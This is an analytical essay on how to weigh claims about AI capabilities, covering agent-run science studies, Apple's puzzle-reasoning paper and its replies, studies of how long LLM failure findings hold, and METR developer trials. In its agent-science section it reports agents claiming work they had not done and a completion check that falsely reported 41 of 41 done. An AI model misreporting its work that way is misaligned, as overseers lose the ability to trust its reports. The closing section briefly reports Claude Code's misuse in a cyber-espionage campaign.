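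Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic deliberately took anything. He suggests that his material may have reached the model in training, but thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" implies. If his account of the research is right, his group already knew of the finding, though it had not been published. Even so, Claude's search would not have been a literature search like GPT-5's unless Claude had learned of the system from him.

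Some evidence suggests that Claude found the pattern independently. In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They also identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These findings explain how Claude could have noticed the pattern, but don't show whether prior knowledge had made it seem worth reporting. Anthropic could check the training data for Mestre's material, or repeat the search with a model trained before he uploaded it.

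The human contribution is also unclear. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real change, because Claude had to judge for itself what was interesting.

### Fifteen open problems in science

Companies mostly announce successes. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, instead reports every attempt by nine AI agents on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, suggested unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a good follow-up would need to contain. The agents had internet access, powerful computers and no time limit.

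None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions for honesty, completeness and scientific success, and 114 failed the honesty check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Some of these false claims came from careless checking. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that ran the experiments. It then based its completion check on that program's list, so the check reported 41 out of 41 complete.

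The result of zero is also partly due to a very strict scoring rule. A paper had to satisfy every item on its checklists, so one that got nearly everything right still failed, as with exact-match scoring. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of the honesty items and 84% of the others. Missing records, such as a timestamped plan, counted against 128 papers, and 83 missed the scientific targets. The study is good evidence that these agents could not reliably complete a research project unaided, but not that their papers contained nothing useful.

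GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers as well as the other models', and it came first. Eleven of its 15 papers passed the honesty check, compared with six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. A bias towards its own work could have affected this ranking but could not explain why no paper passed overall, though excessive strictness could.

Lee and colleagues tested the judge by asking the scientists to review anonymous papers by three other agents. Astra agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, but a judge that failed every paper would also have agreed with them all. None of the reviewed papers was Astra's, so the test could not show whether Astra favours its own work. The scientists also apparently read only the papers, while the honesty check depended on code and logs.

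The researchers chose Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 as judge because Astra's overall verdicts were more consistent. When each model graded a sample of 52 papers four times, Astra gave the same overall verdict all four times for 86.5% of them, and Claude did so for 57.7%. Claude's four verdicts on whether a paper met all three conditions agreed for 51 of the 52 papers, so at least one of its verdicts on the remaining paper must have been a pass. This makes the zero slightly less secure than it looks, and human experts should grade a sample that includes Astra's papers and their logs.

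A smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), did use human judges. Agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, and the researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent's paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The reviewers criticised the choice of experiments and the reasoning as well as the writing, so a strict checklist cannot be the only reason agents do badly at open-ended research.

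Agents working in Lean have an important advantage over those in both studies, because Lean rejects any proof that contains a gap and the agent can then try again. An agent that writes a scientific paper must often rely only on its own judgement to decide whether the work is finished. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them.

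## Critiques of reasoning that claimed too much

Lee and colleagues gave research agents whole projects and drew conclusions mainly about those agents. Other critics have used a failed test to draw conclusions about whether language models can reason or plan at all. The best-known case came from Apple in June 2025, and some of the replies were no more careful than the original.

### Apple's four puzzles

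Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied how reasoning models perform as puzzles get larger. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one while people did better, which suggested that the older questions had leaked into training data. Puzzles allowed the team to raise the difficulty one step at a time without changing the rules, and to check every move with a simulator.

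| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space, without moving any backwards | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
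| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of any pile | Roughly proportional to N |

Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. Some also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had no tools and had to list every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

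On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right answer early, then went on to explore wrong ones. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest ones, which the Apple team called a "complete accuracy collapse".

The reasoning models also wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they wrote less despite having plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

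Some commentators were less cautious than *The Illusion of Thinking* itself. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" and wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". The Guardian ran an adaptation of his essay under a headline about billion-dollar AIs that "break down over puzzles a child can do".

### Small errors in long answers

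A small, constant error rate could explain a fall to zero in Tower of Hanoi without any sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability r, and errors are independent, its chance of a perfect solution with N disks is r raised to the power 2^N − 1. The same effect made arithmetic seem to emerge suddenly under exact-match scoring. The table also gives the length of the answer, assuming ten tokens per move.

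| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Success if r = 99.9% | Success if r = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | effectively 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one puzzle size would succeed 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% of the time at the next five, without any change in how it reasons.

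DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation. It solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and none at nine. Squaring 18.2% gives about 3%, and a model with a 3% success rate has more than a 40% chance of failing 25 times in a row. Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

Claude's results fit a constant error rate less well. Marcus reads Apple's chart as showing that Claude solved a little under 80% of attempts at seven disks and almost none at eight. With a constant error rate per move, it would have solved about 60% at eight. Apple also reports that the first wrong move at eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50. If half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 50, Claude's reliability would have been about 98.6% per move. At that rate it would have solved only about 65% of five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them.

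So Claude probably became less reliable on each move as the puzzle grew, which is a real weakness that a constant error rate cannot explain. But the drop may have been small, since a fall from 99.8% to 98.6% per move would cut the success rate at eight disks from 60% to about 3%.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reject the view that long answers fail because chance errors accumulate. They reran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, and it still failed at eight disks. But the most probable token can still be wrong. R1 had already failed 82% of its ordinary attempts at that size, so its failure at temperature zero is hardly surprising.

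"The Illusion of Thinking" treats it as a sign of inconsistency that models solving the Tower of Hanoi sometimes made an error before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. A constant error rate per move produces this kind of variation by chance. A model that is 99% reliable on every move has a 39% chance of an error in the first 50 moves and a 37% chance of getting through 100 without one.

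The best evidence in "The Illusion of Thinking" against blaming the models' failures on accumulated small errors comes from puzzles other than Tower of Hanoi. Models failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes only 24 moves. At 99% reliability per move, they would have succeeded 79% of the time, so they must have had some more serious difficulty, perhaps in searching for a solution. Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, needs no search, because a simple rule determines every move.

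### A joke reply that contained a good point

The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argued that Apple had mistaken limits on answer length for limits on reasoning. Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

An early draft put the limit for 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models had failed. The calculation assumed that a model writes out the entire list of moves again at every step, and readers pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. It keeps the original conclusion but now argues that models choose to stop early, citing a model that wrote that "the pattern continues" and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

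In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus had already given the best answer to the original argument. He conceded that Apple should have dealt with the length limit for the largest puzzles, but noted that eight disks need only 255 moves, which at ten tokens per move take up 4% of the 64,000 tokens available. Apple's revised paper makes the same argument and drops the results for more than 12 disks.

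9to5Mac (2025) presented Lawsen's reply as "a detailed rebuttal". Lawsen then explained that he had intended it as "obvious satire", and that he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about as good (Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The Decoder reports that he said his reply was full of errors. By June 21, someone had responded to it with a paper that Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) lists as "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking".

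Although it was written as a joke, the critique correctly objected that Apple had set River Crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve. Marcus treated the admission that it was a joke as a further reason to trust Apple's paper.

A two-seat boat can carry at most three pairs across, and a three-seat boat at most five. A boat with four or more seats can carry any number. Apple used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, and the models scored zero on them whatever they did.

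Apple's revised paper drops these cases. It says that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which understates the problem, since those puzzles had no solution. The team is right that the mistake does not affect the smaller puzzles. Models mostly failed with only three pairs, where a solution takes 11 crossings, and Claude usually made an illegal move by the fourth crossing. Lawsen's reply says that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but gives no example of a model that recognised one.

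### Why the models wrote less

Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" interpreted the drop in reasoning tokens on the hardest puzzles as a fundamental limit, because a model that is struggling should use the tokens it has left. Several critics thought it was sensible for the models to stop early on such a tedious task.

One critic, Goedecke (2025), writes in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* that he does not believe language models are on the path to superintelligence. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* reports that in Goedecke's own trials, models decided early on that hundreds of steps were too many and looked for a shortcut. Comparing a puzzle that a model works through with one it tries to avoid working through is then misleading, because the model is doing a different task in each. Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted by The Decoder, called the shorter reasoning "evidence of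 good judgment".

This explanation is plausible for ten disks or more, but it doesn't excuse the errors. Stopping after 50 correct moves and saying so counts as declining the task, but an illegal move at step 50 is an error. Apple's data on first wrong moves suggest that many attempts failed through illegal moves. Its team also discarded answers that did not follow the requested format, which probably removed some outright refusals. A count of refusals, unfinished lists and illegal moves at each puzzle size would show how much each contributed to the collapse. The fall in effort alone doesn't show whether a model is unable to continue or has been trained to keep its answers short.

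### Supplying the method

In one experiment, Apple researchers gave the models the method for solving Tower of Hanoi, but accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. Mirzadeh told Marcus that all the model had to do was "follow the steps", and concluded that its process was "not logical and intelligent".

The result is good evidence that finding the method was not the main obstacle, but it doesn't show what was. Models probably already knew the method for such a famous puzzle, and if so, giving it to them again would not help them avoid slips in carrying it out. The method Apple supplied was also awkward to follow by hand. To move eight disks, the solver must first move seven, which requires first moving six, and so on, so the solver has to keep track of several unfinished steps at once.

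*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a simpler method for the Tower of Hanoi. Its prompt tells the model to write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, for example, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The prompt also gives the disks unfamiliar labels, so that a memorised solution no longer fits, and asks for only the first 30 moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Asking for 30 moves at every size would solve a basic problem with Apple's test, in which every extra disk made both the puzzle and the answer larger.

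When critics suggested that Tower of Hanoi might be a special case, the Apple team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping and again found no improvement. They say this test required "only execution", but the instructions printed in the paper tell the model to try every legal move and go back when it gets stuck, so the model still has to search for the solution. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, uses a better design. Its prompt supplies the optimal strategy for both puzzles and has the model write down each move and the resulting position, so researchers can see whether it chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

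In a reply, Lawsen tried a different change, asking several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen reported "very high accuracy" from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could produce the method without listing 32,767 moves, and someone who only wants the puzzle solved should let them write code.

But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. Marcus and the Apple team both compare this to a calculus exam in which a student uses software to get the right answer without showing any understanding. A more informative test would ask for a program that solves an unfamiliar puzzle, then run it on many cases. Chan asks why anyone should judge the model without the tools it normally has. That is the right question for a customer, but the Apple team had said it was studying the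 model alone.

Apple did not test people on its puzzles. In his first essay, Marcus admits that many people would fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and answers that we invented computers to do such tasks reliably. This is a good argument against using a language model where an ordinary program would do, but it doesn't show that the model cannot reason, since people who fail the puzzle can still reason.

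### A replication with another model

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. No answer came near the length limit, but the model still failed consistently at around eight disks.

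This is strong evidence against the claim that the length limit caused the failures. It doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right. When the researchers had two copies of the model take turns, the copies did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. In most of those attempts, they made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

The River Crossing results were very different when the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini easily solved those with a two-seat boat, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had mostly failed. With a four-seat boat, it reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs (the paper's abstract says "over 100"). It had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-seat boat, which is close to the limit of what can be solved.

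The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the solver only has to notice one pattern and repeat it. With four seats, one pair can ferry another across, come back and repeat, which takes 197 crossings in total. Everyone is always with their own agent, so nobody breaks a rule. Still, Gemini could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row, so length in itself was not the obstacle. In Tower of Hanoi, it also had to keep track of a position that changes in a more complicated way.

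Dellibarda Varela and colleagues sensibly conclude that a puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty. But their discussion mistakenly describes puzzles with a three-seat boat and more than five pairs as easier than the five-pair version, although by the paper's own rule they are impossible.

### A million moves

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported a complete solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used a separate language model call for each move. They discarded answers that showed warning signs and kept asking until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes.

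Voting works because it makes errors very rare. Suppose a model gets a move right with probability q and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

With q = 99% and a lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, so the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 1%. This assumes the votes are independent. If the model nearly always makes the same mistake in a particular position, more votes won't help.

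The million-move solution shows that systems built on language models can carry out long procedures. It does not refute Apple's narrower result, because Apple asked whether a model could do everything in one answer, and in this solution software outside the model divided up the work and counted the votes.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and again reports limits as the puzzles grow. It also acknowledges that in Tower of Hanoi "local reasoning errors compound rapidly", so a drop in perfect solutions still needs the same careful interpretation.

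None of these experiments included the frontier models of autumn 2026. The closest evidence about those models is GPT-6 Astra's strong results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Playing these games is a different task from listing hundreds of moves without a mistake, but the results are hard to reconcile with a general barrier to solving unfamiliar puzzles.

### GSM-Symbolic

Several of the same Apple researchers had published a similar critique in 2024. To make their test, GSM-Symbolic, they turned 100 of the GSM8K school mathematics questions into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to produce 50 versions. Brodsky reports in *AI's mathematical mirage* that most models did significantly worse on the new questions. In *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, Marcus quotes the claim that models were so fragile that changing names "can alter results by ~10%".

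Critics objected on statistical grounds that scores vary between versions of a test even if the changes make no difference to the model. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right. The standard error on 100 questions is then four percentage points, and the best and worst scores across 50 versions would typically be about 18 points apart. The spread would be smaller if the model found some questions very easy and others nearly impossible, but a ten-point difference between two versions could easily be chance.

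Chance is less likely to explain a lower average across many models. Contamination could have raised scores on the original questions, or the new numbers could have made the arithmetic harder. The GSM1k results suggest that contamination mattered little for the strongest models of the time. The lower average was therefore a reason to distrust some GSM8K scores, but weak evidence that language models in general only match patterns.

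A variant called GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant statement to each question, provided better evidence. In one question, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Models subtracted the five, although small kiwis still count. Marcus points out that Robin Jia and Percy Liang found a similar weakness in 2017. The effect is a problem for anyone who gives a model a messy document. A comparison with people on the same questions would still be useful, since a pupil who expects every number in an exam question to matter might also subtract the five.

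### Can language models plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues have long tested language models on planning problems such as Blocks World. They titled a 2022 paper *Large language models still can't plan*. After OpenAI released o1 in 2024, they tested it and gave their new paper a more open title, *LLMs still can't plan; can LRMs?* (LRMs are large reasoning models).

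Shojaee and colleagues describe o1's results as a significant improvement over earlier models, while Marcus emphasises that it did acceptably on small problems and got worse as they grew. Both descriptions can be true. A system that solves small problems but fails large ones has a limited ability to plan, so it is inaccurate to say that it "can't plan".

Apple's own experiments also contradict the flat claim that language models cannot plan. DeepSeek-R1 rearranged four blocks correctly in 44% of attempts, and reasoning models generally beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles. Whether or not the claim was right about the models of 2022, it was already wrong about the reasoning models of early 2025.

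Kambhampati's comment to Marcus on the Apple paper was more careful than his titles. He said that models "don't reliably learn any single underlying algorithm", but that this was "not a complete deal killer". He thinks reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches. On this view, there is no reason to expect the length a model can handle to stay where it was in 2024, so researchers need to measure it for each new model.

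### From one failed test to a missing ability

A failed test shows that a model lacks an ability only if any system with that ability would have passed. That assumption was plainly false for River Crossing with six pairs and a three-seat boat. It is doubtful for a list of 255 moves in which one slip counts as total failure, and for a ten-point difference between two versions of a 100-question test. It is also doubtful for planning, because someone who can plan ten steps ahead may be unable to plan 40. Apple's experiment of giving models the method was a reasonable attempt to rule out one alternative explanation, but several others remained.

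Some of Apple's critics made the opposite mistake and inferred too much from the models' successes. They concluded that the models' reasoning was intact because a model wrote a correct textbook program, or that the original failures were an illusion because a model solved a river-crossing puzzle with a hundred pairs. A model could have achieved either result by recall or by repeating one pattern, so these successes are weak evidence of a general ability.

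The critiques were still right about several things that matter in practice. Apple showed that a model can solve a five-disk puzzle almost every time and nearly always fail the eight-disk version, which has the same rules. A company that tests a product only on small cases may therefore badly overestimate it. GSM-NoOp showed that one irrelevant sentence can make a model answer incorrectly. The planning researchers had good reason to check every step of a plan instead of trusting how sensible it looked. The system that solved 20 disks had to catch mistakes one move at a time, because a single illegal move would have made every later move useless.

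## How long findings of failure last

The claim that language models can't plan has gone out of date. Measuring how often this happens to critical findings requires rerunning the old experiments on new models. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) did this for 50 widely cited findings about language models.

The two Stanford researchers posted their study online on November 2, 2026, without peer review. They tested 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models varied in size and included both open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones.

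### What is left of 50 findings

For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same setup on all the models and compared the effect with the one in the original paper. A relative effect size of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. They fitted a trend line to relative effect size by model release date and read off its value for September 30, 2026. They classified the finding as expired if that value was 0.2 or less.

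In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and looked for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. If the relative effect size is the new rate divided by the old one, this finding expires when 11% of models' citations are fake. A list of 30 references would then still contain about three fakes, so users may still have reason to worry after a finding expires.

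| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text, inventing citations, giving up a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Learning that A is B but not that B is A, social biases, inventing names of software packages, falling for prompts that get around safety rules |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
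| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own writing when judging texts, praising whatever the user prefers, producing uneven "random" numbers |

The findings that no longer hold are mostly about things that models could not do and now can. Findings about models' habits and preferences have usually lasted longer. One exception is the finding that models prefer abstracts written by AI, where the fitted trend now points in the opposite direction.

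Closely related failures can change in opposite directions. Newer models rarely abandon a correct answer because the user objects, but they are more likely than older models to praise what the user likes. Both behaviors are forms of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so this study does not show that sycophancy in general has decreased or increased.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature, states that the findings that no longer hold lasted an average of about 16 months after publication. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematical problems about six weeks after researchers described this behaviour. They continued to describe Black women as resilient unusually often for more than three years.

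Fewer than half of the findings tracked in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) have expired, and those that expired lasted 16 months on average. The paper's statement that most claims about language models "don't hold up a few months after publication" is therefore too strong. The average itself is probably too low for a typical finding, because it leaves out the 28 that have not expired.

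### How the choice of findings and models matters

Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, the 95% interval around the 44% figure would run from about 30% to 58%. Queen and Zou instead chose widely cited findings. Developers have a strong reason to train away a failure that becomes famous, as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" did, but they may never fix an obscure one. The expiry rate for all published findings could well be lower.

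Striking results attract citations, and some of them are striking partly by luck, so repeating a widely cited experiment would on average give a weaker effect even with the original model. Queen and Zou included reproduction checks, which are important for separating findings that have faded from findings that were exaggerated to begin with.

Rerunning the same setup makes the old and new results comparable, but the new results may be contaminated if the answers have entered the training data. A model could have memorised how many times "r" appears in "strawberry" and still miscount the letters in a word that nobody has written about. When a finding concerns questions with fixed answers, testing with new questions would give better evidence that the weakness has gone.

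The trend lines also make the categories look neater than they are. A finding with a fitted value of 0.19 counts as expired and one at 0.21 as only weakened, but with 20 models the difference could easily be chance. The line averages over very different products, and Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some models. Anyone who uses one of those models still has the original problem. If the newer models on the list were also larger, the trend would partly reflect size instead of date.

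Determining when an effect disappeared is even harder. The oldest model in the study dates from July 2024, so the study can't directly date any disappearance before then.

*The Moving Target* provides some separate evidence that results do not carry over from one model to the next. It applied five tests of trustworthiness to three successive generations of four open model families. Scores changed between generations by much more than chance would explain. The study measured the size of these changes regardless of direction, so it supports putting a date on every result but does not show that problems usually fade.

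### Fabricated citations in tests and in print

When Queen and Zou gave Walters and Wilder's prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two models rarely invented citations, though some other models still did. Turner describes the rate for current frontier models as at or approaching zero. This is one of the more convincing cases of a failure finding that no longer holds for frontier models. A literature review has no set answer that a model could have memorised, and the fall in invented citations from 55% to nearly zero does not depend on the cutoff the researchers chose.

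Over the same period, fake citations in published papers became much more common. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

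*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references, including many in preprints, and also found a sharp rise in fake citations. It estimates 146,932 for 2025 alone, whereas Topaz's team found 4,046 in just over three years. The two audits covered different collections of papers, but a gap that large suggests they also counted differently. The direction of the trend is therefore much more certain than the total.

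Fake citations can increase even as models improve, because their number also depends on how many people use the models and whether they check the output. Suppose AI writes 1% of all reference lists and invents half of the entries in them. Later it writes 20% of the lists and invents 5% of the entries. The models now invent entries a tenth as often, but the overall share of fake references has doubled, from 0.5% to 1%.

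Topaz thinks wider use of language models, including older ones, probably caused the increase. A biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days to appear, so papers published in early 2026 mostly reflect the models people were using in 2025. His team does not rule out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell bogus research.

Made-up citations in a short literature review are also only one kind of hallucination. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more from a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.5 made things up in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. The test used models from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. But Queen and Zou also found that such errors in specialist subjects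 have lessened, not disappeared. It would be as misleading to report that AI no longer hallucinates as to keep quoting the 55% figure.

### Research that tests old models

Most people who come across a finding have only the original paper, and the model in it may already have been old when the researchers tested it. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) mentions a study which found that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The study tested models including GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Turner cites an April 2026 paper in PLOS One, which reports that doctoral students consistently outperform "GAI" (generative AI) on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The paper tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner has no complaint about the paper's design, and its discussion section acknowledges the limitation.

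"Frontier Lag", by Gringras and Salahshoor, measured how common this is in 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, coding, law, education and scientific reasoning. For each paper, it compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one available to the public at the time of the test. It made the comparison using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150.

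The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45).

However, the median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with a score on the index. For papers that gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate one. If their estimates were too late, better models would have come out in the meantime and the gap would look larger than it was. At the pace of those two Claude models, dates eight months too late would explain the whole difference between 3.52 and 10.45. Researchers careful enough to report the date may also choose better models. The smaller figure is more accurate for the papers it covers, but those papers may be unusually good.

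The conclusion that researchers test models behind the frontier holds either way, and other work supports the claim that the delay is growing. Bin Tareaf and colleagues, whom Gringras and Salahshoor cite, examined 11,628 entries about language models in medicine from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They found that the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication was increasing.

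Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative results to lag further behind the frontier than papers with positive results, as would happen if critics tended to pick weak models. Their data did not confirm this. A difference could still exist, but the study provides no evidence that sceptics are especially prone to testing old systems.

The same lag weakens a negative result more than a positive one. A report of success tends to remain true because newer models can usually pass the tests that older ones passed. After a report of failure, a reader has to run the test again to know whether newer models would pass.

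Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, and they warn that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A paper about GPT-4o may be accurate about that model, and newer models may have the same problem. Of the 50 findings Queen and Zou examined, 11 persisted or grew stronger. Readers also can't apply Queen and Zou's 44% expiry rate to the papers in "Frontier Lag", because most of those papers are much less famous and many test professional tasks instead of general quirks of language models.

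How long a paper's claim stays true depends largely on its wording. "Doctoral students outscored GPT-4o" will still be true in ten years, but "doctoral students outperform generative AI" could be false by the time the paper is published. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts make class-level claims like the second, and the odds that an abstract contains one rose by about 23% with each year of publication, before any correction for classification errors. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make researchers state what they tested.

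Reiter recommends looking for problems that many models share. This helps somewhat, but the findings still cover only the models that existed at the time. GPT-3.5 was not the only model that invented citations, yet the problem turned out to be temporary for the best models.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR revisited one of its own negative results, a randomised trial published in July 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

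METR said the trial did not show that AI slows down most developers, or that future tools would fail to help these same people on the same projects. The developers already knew their code extremely well, which left less for an assistant to contribute, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

In February 2026, METR reported on a larger trial it had begun the previous August. Developers returning from the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

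The popularity of AI also caused a problem in the later trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped a lot with those tasks, so leaving them out would make it look less useful than it was. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data weak evidence of how much and decided to redesign the experiment.

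The 2025 result was well supported for the people and tools it covered. The update does not show that it was wrong, but it does give some reason to think the slowdown has ended. The separate finding that developers mistakenly believed AI had saved them time may last longer. Even if AI now makes most programmers faster, their own estimates are still poor evidence of how much time it saves.

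## Claims about dangerous capabilities

If METR is wrong about how much time AI saves programmers, companies may buy the wrong software. A mistake about whether AI can help someone make a virus or break into computer networks could do far more harm. Claims about these dangers need as much evidence as other capability claims, but even when the evidence is weak, people have to decide what precautions to take in the meantime.

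### An espionage campaign only Anthropic could see

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention.

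Many security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's report. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont criticised its lack of transparency and said that existing tools could already do what it described. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate cyberattacks* quotes Dan Tentler, who doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them.

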